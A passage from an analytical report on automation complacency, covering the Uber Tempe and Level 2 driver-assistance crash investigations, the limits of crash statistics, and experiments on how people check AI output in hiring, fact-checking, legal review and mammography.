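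Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber itself had become complacent. In a statement attached to the report, he argued that it had dropped the second operator partly because testing seemed to be going so well. Managers made much the same mistake as an inattentive operator when they seldom looked at the videos.

### Probable cause and the criminal case

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little to counter their "automation complacency", and it traced all three failings to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak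 oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable (CityLab, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum of one year in prison, according to KTNV. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation and ordered her to pay restitution for any economic losses (*Sentencing Order*, 2023).

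### Whether Vasquez was to blame

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis by blaming the crash mainly on Vasquez's inattention. The NTSB had described people as very poor at monitoring automation and criticised Uber for relying on one person to do it. If Vasquez's inattention was a predictable result of the job, Green thinks, the main causes must lie elsewhere. He names Herzberg's decision to cross and the failures of Uber, which had far more time, knowledge and money than Vasquez to prevent the crash. He suspects that the NTSB chose Vasquez because her lapse came just before the impact, but Herzberg's actions and the software's failure came just as late.

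Uber's changes after the crash support the part of this argument that concerns the company. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It had also removed the one-second wait, brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber needed time to develop better software, but it could have kept the second operator and reviewed more video at any time.

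The case against Vasquez is that she chose to distract herself. She knew the rule against phones, and video shows her taking one out and putting it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive. The vigilance decrement, which can make people miss rare signals after a long watch, doesn't explain why someone would start a television show. She had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Kelley and another former operator told CityLab that the work led to fatigue and temptation, but both thought she bore much of the blame. The second man, whom Uber had fired for using his own phone in a moving car, said watching the road was "her one job".

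Green goes further and claims that looking away made no difference, because very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road. It was dark, she wore dark clothes, and nobody would have expected her there. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding.

Volvo's simulation suggests that Green is probably wrong about this. The simulated emergency braking started only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but in most variations it slowed the car enough for Herzberg to walk clear. The car had come out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on she would have been where an attentive driver normally looks. An operator would therefore have had about 2.5 seconds to see her and start braking as hard as the Volvo system did. In the simulator study by Lee and colleagues, people supervising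 automation responded 0.6 to 1 second later than people driving by hand, which would use up much, but not all, of that margin. Some attentive operators might still have hit her, because 28 percent of the Volvo employees hit an obstacle on the test track even though nearly all of them were looking at it.

It seems reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for breaking a rule she understood when other people's lives depended on her following it, but this doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility. She had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, about 800 miles, which may explain why looking away felt safe, and other operators were having the same experience. Occasional checks had already caught 18 people with phones, so replacing Vasquez would probably not have solved the problem.

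### How reliable the car was

The NTSB linked Vasquez's complacency to the general finding that people miss more failures when automation fails less often, but Uber's car was not very reliable. 12 News, citing a New York Times report, said Uber's cars had struggled to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo's cars in California went more than 400 times as far between interventions, although the companies may have driven on different kinds of roads and counted interventions differently. A year before the crash, Uber's drivers had taken over every 0.8 miles, according to Morris (2017), but that figure included every kind of disengagement.

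A lap of the 11-mile Tempe route took about 23 minutes, so 13 miles per intervention works out to one about every 27 minutes. The second former operator, who had worked on the same loop, told CityLab that an hour or two could pass without one. If interventions came at random at this rate, about one hour in nine would pass without any, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

At that rate, Vasquez would have had to step in about 60 times during her 73 laps, yet she spent a third of her last drive looking down. A machine apparently doesn't have to be nearly perfect before its supervisor stops watching it. In the 1993 flight-simulator experiment, people similarly missed most failures even though their automation failed often.

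The kind of failure may matter more than the number of failures. The same former operator said that Uber's cars sometimes braked for steam rising from a pothole. An operator who often sees such mistakes may conclude that the car is too cautious about obstacles, and would have little reason to expect it to drive into one. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had probably never seen the car fail to brake for a person directly in its path.

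Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, told CityLab that older systems were in some ways safer because they had problems often enough to keep people ready. He described an early cruise control that detected only moving objects, so test drivers knew to watch whenever the traffic ahead stopped. That weakness was predictable as well as frequent. Uber's operators also had to step in often, but those interventions probably didn't teach them when the car might miss a pedestrian.

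### Why one crash can't locate a peak

Uber's cars were good enough for the operator to relax but not good enough to drive alone, which is the combination people worry about. To find out whether harm peaks at that level of reliability, researchers would need the rate of harm for Uber's cars, which the Tempe crash alone can't establish, and the rates for less reliable and more reliable cars under similar supervision.

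Uber's fleet had passed two million miles by December 2017. If it had reached 2.5 million by the time of the crash, one death would be a rate of 40 per 100 million miles, compared with a national average of about 1.1 in 2013. But with only one death, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to more than 220 per 100 million miles, so Uber's cars could have been about as deadly as ordinary driving or some 200 times worse. The evidence is weaker than even this range suggests, because the calculation treats Uber's fleet as if it were chosen at random, when it is being studied because of the crash.

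The miss rate is just as uncertain. At 13 miles per intervention, Uber's operators would have stepped in about 150,000 times over two million miles. Most of these interventions probably prevented nothing serious, and no published record shows how many prevented a crash. Uber was also removing second operators while its cars were improving, so even a clear rise in crashes after autumn 2017 would not show that greater reliability had caused it.

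## Crash investigations and crash statistics for Level 2 cars

The NTSB has also investigated a few crashes of Level 2 cars in ordinary use. Thousands more appear only in short reports that manufacturers send to the regulator.

### Autopilot crashes from 2016 to 2019

The NTSB investigated four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which a Tesla was using Autopilot. In Williston (2016) and Delray Beach (2019), both in Florida, the car drove under the trailer of a truck crossing its path. In California in 2018, one car steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View and another hit a parked fire engine in Culver City. Only the Culver City driver survived. A later NTSB report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), summarised the findings. In all four crashes, the probable cause included a driver who had relied too much on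 the automation and stopped paying attention. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on his phone. In the other three cases, investigators inferred inattention from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. They also knew that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the Williston trip and had sensed the driver's hands turning the wheel for only 25 seconds. But the Volvo test-track experiments showed that a failure to respond doesn't prove a driver was looking away.

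### Two BlueCruise crashes in 2024

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart. The 2026 report is mainly about these two crashes.

| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
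|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 75 mph | 72 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | None | None |
| Alerts to look at the road in the last 30 seconds | Two | One |
| Gaze recorded in the last five seconds | On the road for one second in total | On the windshield throughout |
| Deaths | One | Two |

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and he could have seen the stopped Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before he hit it. The car alerted him 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before, when the Honda was about 880 feet ahead, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he alternated between looking at the screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2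 seconds). He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The driver monitoring system gave no alert in those five seconds and classified him as attentive. Its five-second timer measured only continuous looks away from the road and restarted whenever the driver looked ahead for as little as 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then ahead for 0.2 would spend 96 percent of the trip looking away from the road without triggering an alert.

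In Philadelphia, the system recorded that the driver was looking through the windshield for the whole five seconds. A picture its camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated a man in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held there. The system recorded him as looking at the road every time, because its camera faced the driver and could not capture anything between the wheel and the windshield. Phone records show she wasn't calling or texting at the time, but they wouldn't show whether she was using an app.

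Other manufacturers' systems may have similar weaknesses. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably against them, and the NTSB considered its camera an improvement on systems that only sense force on the steering wheel. The NTSB asked Ford to make the monitor add up short glances away from the road and recognise phones in the driver's line of sight.

### A failure the drivers could hardly have learned to expect

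Neither car malfunctioned. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car was travelling above 65 mph, unless the sensors had already detected that vehicle moving. Radar can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard on a highway for a false detection is dangerous. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate, so the driver was the only effective backup, as in Tempe. Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary car at highway speed in the dark.

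BlueCruise was therefore very likely to fail whenever this situation arose, however well it drove on average. Its owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off, and drivers had little chance of discovering it themselves, because few people ever encounter a stationary car in a clear highway lane. In ordinary traffic, the car ahead is usually moving when the sensors first detect it, so BlueCruise slows behind it correctly. Bastani and Cachon favour AI with predictable weak spots, but that predictability helps only if the supervisor knows what the weak spots are.

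Stopped cars are rare, which would also have made this one harder to notice. The NTSB cites a laboratory study of this low-prevalence effect, in which people watched driving clips that lasted a fraction of a second. When only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious hazards. The San Antonio driver had much longer to look, about 12 seconds.

Future cars may have better emergency braking as a backup. From September 2029, a federal rule will require emergency braking in most new cars to prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, and to activate at up to 90 mph, including at night. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had started braking 146 feet away, it would have hit the Honda at 39 mph instead of about 74. In crash data that the NTSB cites, that reduction in speed cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from 76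 percent to less than 1 percent.

### How much overreliance explains

The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on overreliance on the automation, but the evidence is much stronger for San Antonio. Police found no sign that the driver was drunk, and investigators found no sign that he was tired. He had bought the car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. At 75 mph, a car covers 550 feet in five seconds. People also look at navigation screens when driving by hand, but few would look away for that long twice in half a minute if they also had to steer. Automation probably made the driver's long looks possible, or at least made them feel safe.

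The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit, and cannabis may have impaired her further. She was also driving 27 mph over the speed limit. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had nearly 8 seconds to see the stopped cars instead of 5, and the car's collision avoidance system would have been more likely to help. She could use BlueCruise at that speed because Ford did not require drivers to turn on the car's speed-limiting feature with it. The NTSB named the lack of this requirement as a contributing factor.

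About 30 percent of US road deaths happen in crashes that involve an alcohol-impaired driver, so this driver might well have crashed without automation. She may also have taken the car out, or picked up her phone, because she expected BlueCruise to do the driving, but no evidence settles that. Alcohol may also have contributed to the San Antonio crash. The man in the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which could be why he had stopped in the middle lane.

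### What the regulator has investigated

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, looks for defects that show up across many crashes. It began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified 467 crashes with a relevant pattern. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In most of the others, the car left a slippery road or the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering. Fewer than half of the crashes were therefore clear cases of a driver failing to catch the automation's mistake.

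In December 2023, while that investigation was still open, Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads, for a software update meant to make drivers pay more attention when using Autopilot. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, after Tesla reported 20 more crashes in cars that had received it. To judge that, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads. The 20 crashes don't show that the recall failed, since nobody expected it to prevent every crash.

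Two further investigations concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's Level 2 system that also handles city streets. The first, which deals with poor visibility, began in October 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that it started from four crashes, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona. By the time NHTSA upgraded it to a more thorough engineering analysis in March 2026, the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Newsday, the software failed to alert drivers quickly when its cameras weren't detecting hazards in fog and other poor conditions. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this one apparently did not. Drivers who see fog still can't tell how much the cameras can detect.

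The second investigation, which NHTSA opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million vehicles and concerns whether FSD breaks traffic laws. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess how well FSD detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings. By then it knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to Asianet Newsable. Some of the complaints probably describe mistakes that drivers noticed in time to correct, which crash reports leave out, but too few drivers complain for anyone to calculate a miss rate from complaints. Neither FSD investigation seems to have led to a recall by late 2026.

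### The crash in Katy, Texas

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove through the wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's self-driving work, replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down and had reached 73 mph (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). NTSB investigators confirmed the override in July (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

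Manufacturers must report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The federal files can therefore include crashes in which the driver floored the accelerator, rather than failed to catch the system's mistake. Counting every fatal crash in those files as a case of complacency would overstate the problem. The same caution applies to the nearly 50 special investigations NHTSA has opened since 2016 into Tesla crashes where it suspected that driver assistance was in use, with about two dozen reported deaths.

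### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

Insurers have made the most careful comparisons. In a 2024 study that the NTSB describes, Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After she allowed for other differences, such as better headlights, the cars with partial automation did not crash less often. The IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience and not a safety feature.

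The study compared cars that had the system with cars that didn't, whether or not drivers switched it on. This avoids the serious bias that would arise because drivers prefer to use automation on easy roads, but it also makes any effect harder to detect. Suppose drivers used the system for a fifth of their driving, and it cut crashes during that driving by 20 percent. If crashes were spread evenly over all their driving, the total would fall by only 4 percent, which a study could easily miss. It could just as easily miss a 20 percent increase in crashes while the system was on. The finding is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but weak evidence against a modest benefit or harm. The systems studied are also now at least seven years old.

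Tesla's figures are far more favourable. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports Tesla's claim that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA about a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety claims and called the analysis behind those claims "weak and misleading".

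People drive on different roads with FSD than without it, which makes the crash rates hard to compare. Suppose crashes per mile are three times as common in cities as on highways. Even if people used FSD only on highways and drove by hand only in cities, the choice of roads would make FSD look three times safer, not nine times. The rest of the difference may come from FSD preventing crashes, but Teslas are also newer than the average car and have emergency braking, and their owners may be more careful than the average driver. A fairer comparison would be with the same Teslas, driven by hand on the same kinds of road.

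Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together. Whenever a driver stops FSD from running a red light, the trip counts as a safe one for FSD. A low crash rate could mean that the software rarely makes dangerous mistakes or that drivers are good at catching them, and only the first would justify watching it less.

Motorhead uses the federal files to reach the opposite conclusion. Between January and September 2026, Teslas using driver assistance had 414 crashes off the highway in which airbags deployed, up 186 percent from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. The combined total was about 2.7 times the year-earlier figure, and Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles driven. If mileage doubled, the crash rate rose by about a third, but if it quadrupled, the rate fell by about a third. Tesla is the only source for the mileage, and its figures are for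 FSD, whereas the crash counts seem to include Autopilot as well.

Comparing manufacturers is even less reliable, because a manufacturer that can detect its crashes will look more dangerous than one that can't. Tesla filed 2,439 of the Level 2 crash reports that NHTSA received between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford filed 35. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. More than half of the new 2023 cars from Ford and eight other large manufacturers could steer and control their speed at the same time, so the NTSB thinks many of their crashes go unreported.

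### Why crash files can't show where harm peaks

Researchers would have to plot harm per mile against reliability to find a peak. Crash files record some of the harm but almost nothing about reliability, because nobody has to report a failure that the driver caught. Ten crashes could come from 20 failures if drivers missed half of them, or from 10,000 failures if drivers missed one in a thousand. Over the same distance, the automation in the first case would be 500 times as reliable as in the second, but the crash files would look the same.

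Calculating harm per mile also requires knowing how many miles were driven. In its investigation of traffic violations, NHTSA had to ask Tesla how far people had driven on FSD. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automation on. In 2026, the NTSB closed that recommendation as unmet and issued new ones that would require cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes and to record what the automation was doing. These changes would give a much better count of crashes, but they don't include mileage reporting.

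Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that in virtually all its reports Tesla also redacts the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. Tesla calls this confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their crash descriptions.

Lambert, who writes for the electric-car site Electrek, has been matching the redacted reports to local news stories by time, place and type of car. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further matches. Matching can identify the victims and sometimes the circumstances, but news stories seldom report where the driver was looking and can't supply the software version.

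Crash counts are hard to interpret without mileage. Teslas using driver assistance had a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). But a growing fleet that uses automation more would set records even if each mile were becoming safer. Lambert similarly notes that Tesla's drivers probably cover more miles with automation than anyone else's.

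### Following one system as it improves

Software updates offer a natural way to test whether harm rises with reliability, because the same owners drive the same cars on the same roads and only the automation changes. No public data set allows this comparison for crashes. The month-long Volvo study covered more than one version of the same system, but it measured distraction. Tesla redacts the software version from its reports, and both Fords in the 2024 crashes were running the original version of BlueCruise. Fortune reported that NHTSA, in its investigation of FSD in poor visibility, asked whether updates had changed the system's performance and how Tesla had judged their effect on safety. The answers could be very informative, but they would cover only one kind of failure.

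Tesla's own safety reports are the closest thing to a time series, and Motorhead finds that the distance between collisions in them has been falling. If FSD became more reliable over the same period, this is what we would expect on the rising side of a peak in the crash rate. But the decline could also have other causes. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 percent within a year, and new users may be less careful than the enthusiasts who bought it first. No one outside Tesla knows how often drivers had to prevent a crash with each version, so it isn't certain that they had to do so less often with newer versions.

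Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether one version of the software is more dangerous than another. If a version caused one death per 100 million miles and people drove a billion miles with it, the expected number of deaths would be ten, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 17. Two equally dangerous versions could look very different. Crashes that set off airbags are common enough to avoid this problem. There were 950 in the first nine months of 2026, and chance would move a count of that size by only about 6 percent either way. If Tesla published the software version for each of these crashes, and the miles driven on each version by type of road, researchers could tell fairly soon whether an update had been followed by more crashes per mile. To know whether the software had got worse or drivers had stopped watching it, they would also need a record of the failures that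 drivers caught.

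## Experiments on people who check AI output

Crash files leave out the failures that drivers catch. Experiments on people who check AI output can count both the errors people catch and the ones they miss, because the experimenter usually knows the right answers. But most of these experiments give everyone the same AI system and compare people's results on the items it got right and the items it got wrong. That comparison can show how far bad advice misleads people. To find out whether people check less carefully when the AI is more accurate, the experimenter has to give different people AI systems of different accuracy.

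### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through an online freelance platform. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew each applicant's maths ability. The recruiters saw only parts of a CV, which they revealed by clicking buttons. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

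He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. The two imperfect systems were prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, before today's language models. The recruiters read how accurate their AI was and practised on 12 applications with feedback. The results come from the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

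| AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 | n/a |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters whose AI was 85 percent accurate spent over a third less time on each application than those whose AI was 75 percent accurate, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they clicked on about as much information, so they seem to have read it faster or thought about it less.

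The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The better AI could have made recruiters anywhere from about four points less accurate to two points more accurate. Dell'Acqua's main result, that people did worse with the better AI, rests on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision. On that scale the difference was about 0.2 points, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on which other variables he adjusted for.

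Still, the AI had improved by ten points, and the recruiters' decisions had barely changed. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointed out that the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if the recruiters had left it alone. The recruiters were wrong on about 26 percent of applications. Accepting every one of the AI's mistakes would explain only 15 of those 26 points, so they must still have been checking its answers and overruling many that were right.

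The averages in the table are too odd to show whether total harm rose with reliability. They imply that recruiters missed about 48 percent of the better AI's mistakes but only 5 percent of the worse one's. If so, the number of AI mistakes that got through would have been roughly 70 per 1,000 applications with the better AI and 14 with the worse one. But the 5 percent is hard to believe, because recruiters working without an AI got 28 percent of all applications wrong, and the instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls.

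Collins also noticed that the two groups had read different descriptions. The better AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some". He suspects that people react more to such words than to the difference between 75 and 85 percent, and he wants a new experiment that mixes the wordings. He expects the finding about time to hold up better than the one about accuracy, which seems right given the p-values.

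In the experiment, recruiters with the better AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with no AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ethan Mollick's popular account in *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, incorrectly says they made worse decisions.

The gain from the 75 percent AI came mainly from recruiters who said they had considerable experience in hiring. They gained less from the perfect AI than beginners did (11 points versus 17) because they overruled it more often, though the same habit seems to help when the AI is mediocre.

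### A model in which mistakes peak in the middle

Dell'Acqua designed the experiment to test a formal model in which the number of mistakes is highest at intermediate AI accuracy. The AI gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. The scores have density a·s^(a−1) among good applicants and a·(1 − s)^(a−1) among the others. At a = 1 the scores are random, and as a grows the two groups' scores separate. The recruiter can rely on the score or exert effort C to find out for certain whether the applicant is good. She does so only when the probability that the applicant is good, given the score, lies between C and 1 − C.

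If half the applicants are good, someone who simply follows the score makes mistakes at a rate of 2^(−a). For the recruiter who checks the doubtful cases, the model implies a rate of

E(a) = [1 + ((1 − C)/C)^(1/(a−1))]^(−a).

Suppose that checking an application is as unwelcome to her as a 10-point drop in her chance of being right, so C = 0.1.

| AI accuracy | Applications she checks | AI mistakes per 1,000 | Share she misses | Mistakes that get through per 1,000 |
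|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| 85% | 49% | 150 | 11% | 16 |
| 99% | 3% | 10 | 24% | 2 |

Harm peaks at about 86 percent accuracy. By her own standards, she is better off with the 85 percent AI than with the 75 percent one, because per 1,000 applications she checks about 310 fewer and lets through only six more mistakes. She trusts the AI only when its chance of being wrong is below 10 percent, so the mistakes she lets through can never reach 10 percent of all applications.

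The peak depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort always gets the right answer. With a useless AI, the recruiter in the model checks everything and makes no mistakes, much as the alert supervisor caught nearly all of a bad machine's failures. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and expected that if checking were imperfect, accuracy would dip and then rise above its starting point. Real recruiters without an AI got more than a quarter of the applications wrong, so their accuracy had far less room to fall.

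His data also don't fit the model on effort. Under the model, a recruiter with no AI should check everything and take the longest. But the unaided recruiters spent about 20 seconds per application, much the same as those with the better AI, so the better AI didn't make people lazier than they were on their own. Recruiters with the worse AI, which was 75 percent accurate, took 30 seconds. It made them work harder, perhaps because it takes time to weigh advice they only half trust.

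### Effort when the AI is confident

Agarwal and colleagues varied the AI's confidence from item to item instead of its overall accuracy. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. For each statement, they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The experimenters had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements rated at 70 percent were true. People could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

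Participants sensibly spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was fifty-fifty.

But people didn't defer to the AI enough. Whenever it rated a statement below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers traced this to overconfidence. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29 percent were true. In a second experiment that September, people made roughly a tenth less effort when they saw the AI's estimates, but they were more accurate (72.3 percent, compared with 68.9 percent without the estimates). The researchers estimated that the drop in effort reduced accuracy only slightly.

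They then used the results to predict that the best mix of people and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. This forecast assumes that people who see an estimate of 95 percent behave the same way whichever AI it comes from. Complacency could break that assumption, because someone who has watched an AI succeed for months might check even its uncertain answers less. Thirty or forty statements are too few to reveal such a change.

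### When the AI is wrong

Comparing people's results on an AI's right and wrong answers is difficult because the items an AI gets wrong also tend to be harder for people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI that checks facts by searching the web, and they had people judge sentences written by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker was right on about 88 percent of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 60 percent of the 280 it was least sure of. Among those 280, people working without help correctly judged 71 percent of the sentences the fact-checker got right and 62 percent of those it got wrong, a gap of almost ten points before anyone had seen the AI's advice.

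The experimenters then varied how much of the AI's output each group saw. One group saw its search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its verdict. Their accuracy rose to 79 percent on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64 percent, no worse than without help. Groups that also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84 to 86 percent when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

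A verdict with only a confidence score also misled people, even though the score showed that the AI was unsure. Another group saw two versions of the output arguing for opposite verdicts. Seeing both neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored them.

The AI was equally accurate in all these groups, so the way it presented its answer must have caused the differences. People also followed the AI's verdicts even though about four in ten were wrong and they had been warned repeatedly that the verdicts could mislead them. People can evidently rely too much on an AI even when its record is far from perfect.

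Showing the evidence no longer made a measurable difference when the researchers later repeated the test with the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75 to 83 percent. The full output with verdict and confidence now lowered people's accuracy on the difficult sentences, so assistance that helps beginners can hurt people with more skill.

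Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a different kind of help on a wider range of questions, including science problems, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. People saw the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this raised accuracy from 28 to 38 percent. The gain was 17 points where the AI's answer was right and about 5 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong.

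This difference is weak evidence for the over-reliance they infer from it, because correct suggestions would be expected to help more than wrong ones even if people didn't over-rely on them. Showing over-reliance would require people to do worse with the wrong suggestion than without it, as they did with the verdicts in the DeepMind study. A better sign of over-reliance is that people tended to fix on the AI's first answer and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

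The study also found that people could have caught few of the AI's mistakes. GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 31 percent of the questions in the main test. By the researchers' count, people who hadn't seen its answers were right where it was wrong on only 8.9 percent of all questions, so they would have corrected fewer than a third of its mistakes. They were members of the public, and the questions included graduate-level science, so experts might do better. But supervisors who don't know the answer may miss a mistake even when they check carefully.

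### A study in which reviewers caught most mistakes

The results were better in a task where reviewers could look up every answer. In American debt cases, the defendant often never responds, and a court may then rule for the creditor. Before it does, somebody has to check that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that reports whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it.

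Students with the AI assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those without it and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students would have avoided. Overall, the AI's correct advice helped them more than those mistakes hurt them.

The cases in the sample contained 89 failed requirements. Unaided students found about 67 of them and students with the assistant found about 75, by a rough count from the published figures. The numbers are small, and on one requirement, the debtor's address, the students with the assistant found one fewer.

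Several features of the task probably helped. Each question had a yes-or-no answer somewhere in the file, and the quotations showed where it was. The software kept only quotations it could find in the original documents, so the AI couldn't invent one. The students had just had 80 minutes of training, and they had nothing else to do. Staff at the Los Angeles court where the cases came from spend about four minutes on a case with more than a dozen requirements, which is less than 20 seconds per requirement. If the court adopted the assistant to save time, its staff could have a higher miss rate than the students did.

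Everyone who had help used the same assistant, which was right in 87 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the requirement. The results show that people can catch most of a fairly accurate AI's mistakes, but not how many they would catch if the AI were more accurate.

### Reading medical images

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, mammogram readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Some of this 60-point gap could arise because the AI fails on harder images. But the corresponding gap for unaided fact-checkers at DeepMind was 10 points, so the suggestions themselves probably explain most of it.

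This experiment also compared right and wrong advice from a single source. Readers erred in four in five of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. They might do the same with a much less accurate AI, or they might learn to distrust it. The 60-point gap is strong evidence of automation bias, but it can't show whether readers defer more as an AI becomes more accurate.

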